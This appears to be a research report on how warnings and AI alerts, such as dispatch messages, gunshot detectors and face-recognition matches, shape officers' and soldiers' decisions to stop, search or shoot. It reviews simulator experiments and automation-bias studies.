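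The example also shows that an officer who can wait for more evidence makes fewer mistakes, even with a biased starting point. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers time to wait.

### What a gun warning changes

Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, used the model to test which of these happens. Participants looked at photographs of men holding a handgun or a harmless object, such as a wallet or a soda can, and had 650 milliseconds to press "shoot" or "don't shoot". Before each photograph, a message correctly gave the man's race and sex. On half the trials, it also said that he was armed, which was true 75% of the time. Participants knew that the weapon information was "generally (but not always)" correct.

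In the third experiment, about 50 officers from a large Midwestern department did the version with messages. They shot 21.7% of the unarmed men when the message said the man was armed and 13.3% when it did not mention a weapon. But the warning reduced their errors with armed men, whom they failed to shoot 14.5% of the time after a warning and 25.0% of the time without one. Students showed the same pattern.

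The warning moved the starting point slightly away from "shoot", by about 0.07 for officers, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The shift was in the same direction in two experiments. The warning still increased mistaken shots because it affected the drift rate. When the message had said "armed", harmless objects gave weaker evidence against shooting, and this outweighed the more cautious starting point.

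This odd result might mean that the model cannot detect a bias towards shooting. To check, Johnson and colleagues gave 102 students points that rewarded shooting in one block of trials and holding fire in another. The starting point was 0.535 when the points rewarded shooting and 0.497 when they rewarded holding fire, so the measure responds to an incentive to shoot, although the points also changed the drift rate.

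The researchers suspect that participants who knew the warning could be wrong overcompensated for it. Several officers and students reported trying to ignore the message, but their errors show that they failed. The message may have changed the question they asked themselves from "What is he holding?" to "Is he holding a gun?" The experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, reminding officers that alerts are often false would make them more cautious on the way to a scene but would not fully protect them from misreading what they see there.

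Whether warnings do more good than harm depends on their positive predictive value, the share of them that are true. If 75 of 100 warnings were true, then at the error rates of the 50 officers, the warnings would add about two mistaken shots at unarmed men and prevent about eight failures to shoot armed ones. If only four were true, as in the school camera example, they would add about eight mistaken shots and prevent fewer than one failure to shoot. The two effects balance when about 44% of warnings are true, if both kinds of mistake count equally.

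These calculations are only a rough guide. Pressing a button in under a second is very different from firing a gun at someone, and officers who learned that 96% of warnings were false would probably discount them. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of the warning itself, because only 25% of the men were armed when the message did not mention a weapon, and participants may have noticed this.

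### Race and police experience

Officers did better than students in these experiments. In the one that compared them most directly, officers chose wrongly 15.1% of the time and students 21.2%. In the model, this difference comes mainly from officers' greater skill at telling guns from other objects. Officers were also somewhat more cautious. Training could explain the difference, but so could age or the kind of person who joins the police.

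When participants received no message, students saw objects as more gun-like when Black men held them. Officers started slightly closer to a decision to shoot when the man was Black, but their caution kept this from causing a significant difference in whom they shot. Some officers' bias was up to four times the average. When a message told participants the man's race, the model's estimates showed no racial bias in either group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that accurate information reduces ambiguity, which leaves less room for stereotypes.

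A more realistic experiment gives reason to doubt that advance information generally has this benefit. Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues, in *Modeling Police Officers’ Deadly Force Decisions in an Immersive Shooting Simulator* (2025), had 659 Milwaukee officers respond to video scenes with a realistic handgun. Each of the eight scenarios had its own dispatch message, from a minor traffic violation to an armed robbery suspect whom someone had identified. In each scenario the suspect was calm or hostile, and he pulled out a gun or something harmless or, in some scenes, showed his empty hands.

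Officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed white ones, but only when the suspects were not hostile. Replication Index's *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical review, estimates that they did so about 1.5 times as often, with a plausible range from no difference to twice as often. The effect arose as officers took in the object, and officers showed no initial bias against Black suspects in the model. The earlier experiment found the reverse for officers, so it is still unclear at which stage race affects the decision.

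The Milwaukee officers received a dispatch message every time, but the racial difference remained. According to the study's supplement, these messages described the incident and did not give the suspect's race. The earlier result therefore applies, at most, to messages that accurately describe the person, and a gunshot alert does not describe anyone.

In Milwaukee, the scenario and the suspect's behaviour mattered most. According to Pleskac and colleagues, they worked by changing officers' initial readiness to shoot, which is the starting point in the model. A scene that unfolds over many seconds may shift that starting point more effectively than a line of text before a photograph. But each scenario always came with the same message, so nobody can separate the effect of the message from that of the alley, the traffic stop or the robbery suspect.

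The simulator also recorded whether and when officers put a hand around the grip of their gun, an earlier step in escalation. They did so in 73% of the trials analysed for this measure, on average about 14 seconds into the scene. Neither the suspect's race nor his behaviour made a detectable difference.

### Experiments that found no effect

Two smaller studies did not find that warnings cause mistaken shootings. *Virtual reality for law enforcement training* (2022) reports a test at a policing conference, where 77 volunteers wearing headsets met a man who was acting strangely and holding either a gun or a phone. Some volunteers received a priming message first. The study found no significant effect of the message, though volunteers who worked in law enforcement made more accurate decisions than the others.

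This is weak evidence against Taylor's result. If the researchers split the volunteers evenly, each of the four combinations of message and object had about 19 people, only half of them from law enforcement. With groups that small, an effect as large as Taylor's would fail to reach statistical significance about four times in ten, and smaller effects would usually go undetected.

In *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, Forepaugh (2020) tested a small sample of undergraduates in realistic simulations. Those who expected a threat made more accurate decisions and were no more likely to shoot an unarmed suspect. The threat in the dispatch message affected the students' decisions more than the suspect's race did.

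Neither study repeated Taylor's design with a comparable number of officers. Taylor and Johnson and colleagues both tested sworn officers and found an effect in the same direction, but it was 34 percentage points in Taylor's study and about 8 in the other. Taylor designed his scene to be as ambiguous as possible, with a man who thrusts an object at the officer, whereas the photographs Johnson and colleagues used simply showed the object. Warnings probably matter most when the scene is hardest to interpret.

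### What happens on real calls

Evidence from real 911 calls fits this. In Gillooly's Michigan study, call-takers' ratings had the strongest effect on calls about mental health crises. On those calls, police were six times as likely to record a high priority themselves if an "alarmist" call-taker, one who often gave high ratings, had handled the call. For assaults, they were twice as likely, according to the Council on Criminal Justice. A person in a mental health crisis is often harder to assess than a fight, so officers may rely more on the call-taker's rating.

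Gillooly's results may reflect paperwork, since an officer who keeps the priority code that dispatch assigned may be saving time and may have judged the scene independently. Time-saving is a less likely explanation for arrests. A dissertation, *Personnel Economics in Policing* (2025), also uses the near-random assignment of call-takers and finds that police were 37.7% more likely to make an arrest at calls that the call-taker had rated as risky. In borderline cases, the misdemeanour arrests that followed a risky rating were 14.9 percentage points less likely to end in a conviction. The ratings therefore seem to have led to arrests on weaker grounds, which the study attributes largely to officers' perceptions.

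The effect was negligible when the officer was more experienced or the same race as the civilian. Officers who can judge a situation themselves apparently rely less on the rating. The officers in Taylor's study had 11 years of experience on average but still followed the message, perhaps because they had no time to use that experience when a man pointed an object at them.

A threat label also determines who arrives. In Columbus, Ohio, call-takers choose from nearly 130 codes. "Person with a gun" requires a sergeant, a helicopter and at least two officers, one of them trained with a shotgun or rifle. "Suicide attempt" requires two officers, one with crisis training. An incident can fit both codes, and the call-taker has seconds to choose. The dissertation found that sending one more officer raised the likelihood of an arrest by 24%.

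In *Coding Bias*, Pandey (2024) examined which people call-takers in Columbus code as a "person with a gun." She used a language model to group calls with similar written summaries, then compared calls within the same group and precinct. In domestic conflicts that might involve a gun, call-takers were 9.6 percentage points more likely to choose that code when the person involved was not white. In mental health crises, the gap was 6.2 points. But call-takers wrote the summaries themselves, so two calls with similar summaries may have sounded different on the phone.

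Police were also 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an arrest in these domestic conflicts when the person was not white. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Pandey accounted for the dispatch decisions. This is consistent with biased codes leading to additional arrests, but she describes the link as suggestive and found nothing similar for other calls.

None of these studies shows that a higher rating leads officers to use more force. Some arrests involve force, so an effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

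### From dispatchers' messages to AI alerts

The findings apply most directly when a dispatcher reads out a camera alert, because the officer may then hear almost the same words as Taylor's officers did. In the model, a warning matters only through its effect on the officer's starting point and reading of the evidence, regardless of who produced it. Whether officers give a message more weight because a machine produced it is a separate question.

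Gunshot alerts are less like what the experiments tested. Taylor's message linked a gun to a particular man, and the man on the screen matched his description. A gunshot alert gives only a place and a time. Officers who arrive may slightly suspect everyone on the street, or suspect only the person who walks away fastest, but neither simulator experiment tested this.

Experience with false alerts may also weaken the effect. The officers in Taylor's study had no past record by which to judge the message. New York officers have a lot of experience with gunshot alerts, and in one month they confirmed a shooting at only 13% of them. But experience alone may not be enough. In Johnson and colleagues' experiments, officers went through 160 photographs and learned after each choice whether it was right, but they still made more mistakes after false warnings.

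The simulator percentages do not predict how often officers would shoot in real encounters. About half of Taylor's officers met a man with a gun, and the Milwaukee officers fired in 53% of trials. Both rates are far higher than in real encounters. The 62% applies to an officer who is already facing a man, has a weapon in hand and must react to a sudden movement. Most false alerts do not lead to that situation. They would more often lead to stops, handcuffing and pointed guns, none of which Taylor measured.

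Human messages, unlike microphone alerts, can also be deliberately false. An emergency dispatch director told Johnson and colleagues that some callers invent a weapon to get the police to come faster. But a call-taker can ask a caller questions. Gillooly divides call-taking into extracting, interpreting and classifying information, and a detector alert comes with nobody to question for more. When Gillooly was a call-taker, a veteran dispatcher stepped in to check her report of a suspicious person and asked whether she was sure that the caller did not know the man, according to Suffolk University's *The first lesson of fielding 911 calls* (2022).

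Software may also take over part of the call-taker's job. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven language models on rating police calls on a five-level priority scale that US dispatch centres use. Human call-takers assign 46% of calls to the level for violent events that are happening or have just happened. A model that exaggerated threats would affect every call in the city, not just those that one call-taker answers.

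Existing rules already work poorly for ambiguous calls. Gillooly and the law professor Barry Friedman found that Denver and San Francisco's rigid protocols for deciding when to send unarmed responders did not suit many street crises. Some call-takers found ways around the rules, and at other times staff defaulted to sending police who were not needed (American Society of Criminology, *Study on Two U.S. Cities’ Alternative Non-Police Response to 911 Programs*, 2026). A model that assigned the codes by itself would remove both the good and the bad workarounds.

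If one model rated every call by the same standard, its effect would be harder to measure, because researchers could no longer compare cautious call-takers with alarmist ones. A city that wanted to know whether the ratings led to more arrests or more force would have to vary them itself, for example by randomly changing the threshold for a high-priority rating in borderline cases.

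## Whether people defer to a machine's threat assessment

In experiments that compared the two directly, people treated advice from an AI much like advice from a human. But how often they followed the advice varied widely. They rejected most wrong advice in one experiment and usually followed random advice about whom to kill in another.

Whether someone should defer to a machine depends on how accurate each of them is and on how common real threats are. Suppose an officer correctly judges whether an object is a gun 70% of the time, a machine does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If guns and harmless objects are equally common, the machine is right in 79% of their disagreements, so the officer should usually follow it. But if only one object in 100 is a gun, and the machine reports a gun where the officer sees none, the machine is right only 4% of the time. Laboratory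 tasks tend to resemble the first case, and many police alerts resemble the second.

### Identifying aircraft with a fictional aid

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge an aircraft with some of its features hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a fictional teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some teammates had "undergone extensive testing and training", while others were still being tested. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

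Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. The teammate's advice was right half the time on a two-way choice, so it would have disagreed with about half of their answers. If participants rarely changed an answer that the teammate had confirmed, they must have given way in nearly half of the disagreements. They had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, so following the advice would have lowered their accuracy only slightly.

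Participants followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but they followed a half-tested AI more often than a half-tested human, so they had no general preference for machines.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group. The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex, and views and knowledge of AI. The study's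 headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they also count rounds in which the AI was right.

The real gap between cadets and the young public may be wider. Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, and cadets probably had more right first answers, since they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the young public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they count as algorithm aversion. That figure probably greatly overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

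The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI and about making decisions in combat. But the academy also selects its students, more of the cadets were men, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was not, whereas young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. This difference suggests better judgment among the cadets, and some people can evidently use information about an aid's reliability if they get it.

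### Random advice about whom to kill

People deferred far more in Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Its two experiments tested 135 students in a laboratory and 423 US adults online. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say from memory which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously.

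When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and the online participants did so 67.3% of the time. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. Participants changed their decisions about whether to kill about as often as they changed their identifications.

Since enemies and civilians were equally common, the students should have followed only a robot that was right more than 72% of the time. They had no evidence that this one was that accurate, and it had told them it could make mistakes. But they also never learned who had been right in earlier rounds. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with them in about four of the 12 rounds, and this one disagreed in six, a difference too small to notice. Online participants rated the robot as better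 at the task than themselves.

Making the robot seem human made little difference. Participants reversed their answers 65% of the time in response to a machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and 68% of the time in response to a talking humanoid. A plain message on an officer's phone might therefore be enough to sway the officer.

In both experiments, people were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. If officers behave like this, a false reassurance will sway them more easily than a false alert. But officers may behave differently, because a needless pat-down is much less serious than a missile fired at children. An officer who misses a gun may also die, whereas the drone operators were in no danger.

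Holbrook and colleagues note that their task does not resemble real military procedures. It tested participants' memory of something they could not look at again. Officers responding to a gunshot alert are in a similar position, since the sound is over before they arrive, but a camera alert usually comes with a picture.

People can sound more sceptical of AI advice than their behaviour suggests. *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in the military, reports that participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none described following it blindly. Urquhart and Miranda (2021), in *Policing faces*, found concern and scepticism about live face recognition among 26 frontline British officers. People can doubt a machine's moral judgement and still trust it to detect threats. They may also be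 unaware that it influences them, as the officers in Taylor's simulator seem to have been.

### London officers and face matches

Police in London deferred to a live face recognition system that was often wrong. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) describe six trials of the system, which they watched in 2018 and 2019. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and issued an alert when two faces scored at least 0.55 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Officers in a control room then compared the pictures and decided, on the balance of probability, whether to have the person stopped.

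Of the 42 matches that the researchers analysed, officers judged 26 credible. They lost four of these people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 were not the person on the watchlist. The record looks quite different before and after the first time that officers rejected a match, midway through the third trial:

| | Matches | Judged credible | People stopped | Correct matches among those stopped |
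|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first rejection | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| From the first rejection onwards | 35 | 19 | 15 | 7 |

Officers may have learned from the early mistakes, since each identity check soon showed whether the match was right. But the force also refined its watchlist criteria in December 2018, the month officers first rejected a match, and the numbers are small. It is also unclear how often officers were right to reject a match, because they normally didn't check the person's identity after rejecting one.

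The similarity scores could have helped officers judge which matches to trust. In the third, fourth and fifth trials, all four people they stopped on a score above 0.6 were correct matches, compared with one of the five they stopped on a lower score.

Officers sometimes stop people for reasons other than trust in the software. At Romford, in east London, the policy was to intervene when officers in the control van disagreed about a match. This leads to a stop, as automation bias would, even if half the officers doubt the machine. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer made a very quick decision and ran after a person whom the software had matched wrongly.

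More careful review would not always have helped. The next day, officers in the van were deciding that a correct match was probably wrong, because the ages seemed different, while a colleague hurried out to stop the person. At Romford, the control room rejected another correct match, but officers in the street stopped the person anyway because the alert had also reached their handheld device.

Most of these wrong matches led to an identity check, which is a low level of escalation. But when someone refused to give fingerprints in the street, as happened at Romford, officers could arrest the person and identify them at a police station.

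In *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, Thompson (2019) writes that the Metropolitan Police attacked the report's findings. The police probably don't dispute the number of stops, which Fussey and Murray had checked with the force's evaluation team.

The error rates are out of date, however. *The Watching Cut*, a blog post by morganhalewriter that is critical of the technology, reports that the force's systems generated 2,077 alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, of which the force has publicly confirmed ten as false. If the true number of false alerts is close to ten, an officer who accepts almost every match today is behaving sensibly, but gets very little practice at spotting a wrong one.

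### Advice that fits what people already think

An alert usually reaches someone who already has an opinion about the place or the person. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how such opinions affect trust in AI recommendations among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each crime chose one of two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI, modelled on a system the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place police would usually prefer. After the robbery, for example, police would usually prefer the place near the motorway, because such robbers tend to escape in fast cars.

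Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the place that police would usually prefer. When the AI gave no explanation, they rated their trust in that advice at an average of 5.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.73 for the opposite advice. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than blind trust in AI.

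The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A score of 4.73 is above the middle of the scale, so officers on average had some trust even in advice that went against normal police judgment. The researchers also excluded a group that received no advice from their analysis. Without knowing where officers would have gone unaided, nobody can tell how many the AI persuaded. Neither place was objectively correct, so the aid had no error rate and the experiment could not measure over-reliance.

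In Holbrook's experiments, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100 when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random. A false alert could similarly make an officer surer of a suspicion they already had.

If officers and guards trust mainly the alerts that fit their existing suspicions, alerts could also affect some groups more than others. In research reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues, Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often when the defendant was Black. Officials who disregard scores selectively can treat two people unequally even when their scores are the same.

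Explaining the machine's reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. The Dutch officers' trust did not change significantly when the AI's output included reasons. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a predictive policing experiment with retired police officers and lay people. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions.

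The child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania is the most encouraging case, since staff there often overrode scores that a technical fault had made wrong. But they were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. In 2016 and 2017, the tool rated families from 1 to 20. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those the fault had scored too low and about 30% of the rest. They were not clearly less likely to investigate when the fault had made the score too high, except among the highest scores.

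The tool marked the riskiest calls as "mandatory" to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of the calls with this label, and 57% of those that received it by mistake. Some of the families with mistaken labels may have needed an investigation anyway, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones.

False alarms are the errors that matter most for unjustified force. The hotline's staff may have caught some because they learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had always worked with a score would do as well. Police departments will face the same question as they hire officers who have never patrolled without alerts.

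### What makes people rely on an alert

A little knowledge of AI may be worse than none. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25% among people with more background and fell to 16% among those with the most. There is also some evidence that background in AI helps people choose better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. In the later comparison with cadets, however, background in AI did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

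Confidence has a more consistent effect. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18% of the AI's recommendations, and people who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. Holbrook's students had been about 66% confident in the answers they kept after the robot disagreed, and 49% confident in those they changed. An officer is therefore most likely to defer when the scene is hardest to see clearly. That helps if the alert is accurate, but the darkness or distance that makes an object hard for the officer to see can also cause a camera-based system to misidentify it.

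The effect of time pressure is harder to isolate. Participants in the aircraft study changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the difficult rounds, but those rounds combined several kinds of difficulty and always came last, when people may have been tired.

A heavy workload can mean that nobody reviews an alert before an officer acts on it. At Romford, two matches came within a minute of each other. The control room was still dealing with the first and had nobody free to handle the second, so an officer in the street who had received the second match on a tablet stopped the person, and the match was wrong. Systems that send alerts straight to officers' phones make it easier for this to happen, because officers receive the alert whether or not anyone has had time to review it.

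A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. As detectors improve, people may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining false alerts. But the number of harmful mistakes can fall anyway. If a detector issues a tenth as many false alerts and reviewers catch 50% of them instead of 80%, the number that get through drops by three quarters.

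### Why many false alerts can lead to neglect

Studies reviewed by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people rely less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, although giving people some control over the algorithm can counteract this effect. To illustrate roughly how fast trust can fall, suppose a new officer believes that 75% of gunshot alerts are true, about as firmly as if three of four past alerts had been true. If the next ten alerts turn up nothing and the officer counts them all as false, the estimate falls to three in 14, or 21%.

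The officer may well be too pessimistic, because an unconfirmed alert can still be correct. An officer who finds an empty street can't tell whether the alert was wrong, whereas the London officers learned whether each person they stopped was the right one. Holbrook's participants learned nothing about the robot's mistakes and kept following it.

Face recognition in South Wales gave operators reason to doubt its alerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, the software produced 2,632 matches, and operators judged only 78 of them credible. Many of the watchlist photographs were of poor quality, so most of the rejections were probably right. But distrust can also depend on which matches an operator happens to see. During one deployment, an operator who had seen few correct matches began to trust the alerts less, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests with the same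 technology.

Whether low trust leads to neglect depends on what the alert asks people to do. If missing a real threat is *k* times as bad as acting needlessly, acting is worthwhile when

chance that the alert is true > 1 / (1 + *k*)

Suppose the officer considers it three times as bad to miss evidence of a shooting as to search a street for nothing. A search is then worthwhile only if the chance of finding evidence is above 25%, so at 21% the officer will drive past. But the officer may consider it 50 times as bad to meet a gunman unprepared as to keep a hand near the holster for no reason. That precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting a gunman is above 2%.

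The same history of false alerts can therefore make officers less thorough without making them less ready to use force. They may respond slowly, search little and speak to fewer people, so they have fewer occasions to use force. But they may be as wary as ever when they meet someone who behaves oddly. They may also give too little weight to the harm of drawing a gun needlessly, because much of that harm falls on the person facing it.

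None of the experiments described here gave working officers or guards a random mixture of true and false threat alerts and then measured how much force they used. The aircraft and drone studies used fictional aids and mostly civilians, and the Dutch experiment asked officers where to wait for a suspect. A direct test could put officers through many simulated calls, vary the share of true alerts between groups, and record how closely officers search as well as when they draw a gun.

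Distrust can also lead to force when people ignore a reassuring message. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own mistaken judgment. An officer who has learned to disregard a camera system's warnings may also disregard its message that a reviewer has found no gun.

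## How the wording of an alert changes the response

Officers' trust in an alert depends on both the system's record and the wording of the message. An alert that reads "Gun detected, 90%, high risk, unreviewed" contains a claim about what is there, a confidence figure, a risk category and a review status. A vendor or police department can change any of these without changing the detector. Most of the evidence on the effects of such changes comes from face matching, industrial alarms and military research.

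### How a label shifts a judgment

A two-word label can affect how people interpret a picture. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Some volunteers saw no label. Others saw either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one, and were told that the label came from a computer or a human. The researchers swapped the labels between two versions of the questionnaire, so the labels were right half the time.

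| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | *d*′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose each pair of faces gives the viewer an impression of similarity that can be placed on a scale. Pairs showing the same person score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The viewer says "same" when the impression is stronger than some cut-off, the criterion. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is measured from the midpoint between them, and a lower value means that the viewer says "same" more readily:

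*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-positive rate)

*c* = −½ × (*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-positive rate))

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the "same person" label, *z*(0.72) is 0.58 and *z*(0.25) is −0.67, so *d*′ is about 1.25 and *c* about 0.05. With the "different people" label, *c* rises to 0.27, which means volunteers needed more similarity before saying "same". The differences in *d*′ are within the margin of error, so volunteers apparently still looked at the faces despite the labels.

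A small shift like this can do a lot of harm when real threats are rare. Suppose people check 100 alerts, of which only four are true, and make errors at the same rates as the volunteers. Compared with the "different people" label, the "same person" label would lead them to accept about eight more false alerts but only 0.24 more true ones, or about one more true alert for every 400 checked.

A shift in the criterion is not always a mistake, because a label that is usually right deserves some weight. If a share *p* of alerts is true, and missing a real threat is *k* times as bad as acting needlessly, the best criterion is

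best *c* = ln((1 − *p*) / (*p* × *k*)) / *d*′

Suppose 4% of alerts are real threats (*p*), and the person checking the picture can tell threats from harmless objects with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.4. If a missed threat and a needless response are equally bad, the best criterion is about 2.3, which means accepting an alert only when the picture is very convincing. If a missed threat is 24 times as bad, the best criterion is 0, which favours neither accepting nor rejecting the alert. The wording of an alert should therefore help people judge *p*. "Gun detected" doesn't indicate how likely the alert is to be right.

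The officers in Johnson and colleagues' photograph experiment showed a similar pattern. Their average error rates give a *d*′ of about 1.8 with or without the message that the man was armed, but the message lowered the criterion for shooting from 0.22 to −0.14. Signal detection theory can't explain why the criterion fell, but the drift diffusion model suggested that harmless objects looked more like guns after the message.

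Saying that a label came from a computer rather than a person made almost no difference to its influence. The "same person" label produced 8.7 percentage points more false matches than the "different people" label when attributed to a computer, and 8.3 points more when attributed to a human. Yet 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Adding "AI-generated" to an alert may therefore do little to weaken its influence.

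Telling people to ignore a label may not stop it from influencing them. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann told participants that some labels were wrong and that they should disregard them. The labels were correct in 60% of cases, wrong in 20% and "unresolved" in the rest. Participants still did better when the label was right and worse when it was wrong. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) found that people rely on such labels more when they are short of time, as officers usually are.

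A general warning that doesn't single anyone out can have a similar effect. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Before each set of encounters, they read a briefing on whether there was a general threat in the area. Being warned of a threat made them more likely to report hostile people, but did not significantly improve their detection of real enemies. They also mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies slightly more often, although this effect was marginal. A gunshot alert also describes nobody in particular, so it is more like this briefing than like Taylor's dispatch message.

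### From "gun" to "possible gun"

Designers of industrial alarms have tried to express doubt through graded wording. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system checked containers of a product, and the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container that it flagged. They also had arithmetic to do and could not inspect the containers themselves. Each student used one of three systems, which were equally good at detecting faults and issued 68 alerts each:

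| System and message | Alerts | Share true | Alerts that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert: "too high" (red) | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two kinds: "potentially too high" (yellow) | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Two kinds: "too high" (red) | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three kinds: "potentially too high" (yellow) | 34 | 18% | 1 |
| Three kinds: "probably too high" (amber) | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three kinds: "too high" (red) | 16 | 88% | 16 |

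Graded alerts reduced needless repairs. Because the students had only the message to guide them, the figures imply about 22 needless repairs with one kind of alert, 10 with two kinds and 9 with three. The number of missed faults did not fall significantly.

These results don't isolate the effect of the word "potentially", because each phrase also had its own colour and, after a practice round, the researchers told the students how often each kind of alert was true. Students acted on the same red message, "too high", 56% of the time when it was true in 43% of cases, and every time when it was true in 88%. They evidently responded to the alert's known reliability as well as to its wording. A police department that changed "gun" to "possible gun" on every alert would give officers no way to tell the stronger alerts from the weaker ones.

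The students ignored almost all of the weakest alerts in the three-level system. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that they may have treated yellow like green, in which case a single alert with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well. In the simulation, a needless repair carried the same penalty as a missed fault, but a school would not want its staff to ignore 33 of 34 "possible gun" alerts when six of the 34 showed real guns. The weakest category therefore needs an action that staff can easily take every time, such as looking at the image.

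### Giving a confidence level

The reliability of a system is hard to learn from experience. Part of the Canadian research studied a device that sends a laser signal from a soldier's rifle to another soldier's helmet. A working transponder on the helmet sends back a signal that the soldier is friendly. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. According to Bryant, soldiers appear to have trouble judging how much weight to give such an unclear result.

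Participants in the simulations had difficulty estimating how reliable the device was, but they relied on it appropriately when told its true reliability. The researchers judged this by comparing how much evidence each participant needed before treating a target as an enemy with the ideal amount, calculated from how common enemies were and how serious each kind of mistake was. In a later experiment that compared ways of displaying the reliability, a symbol that faded as reliability fell helped participants distinguish friends from enemies. Participants also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability. An alert that showed "gun" in large type and its reliability on another screen would separate these two pieces of information.

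*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) describes a live-fire study in which 12 military police soldiers fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets they shot at. The study was small, but it shows that an aid can influence people firing real weapons.

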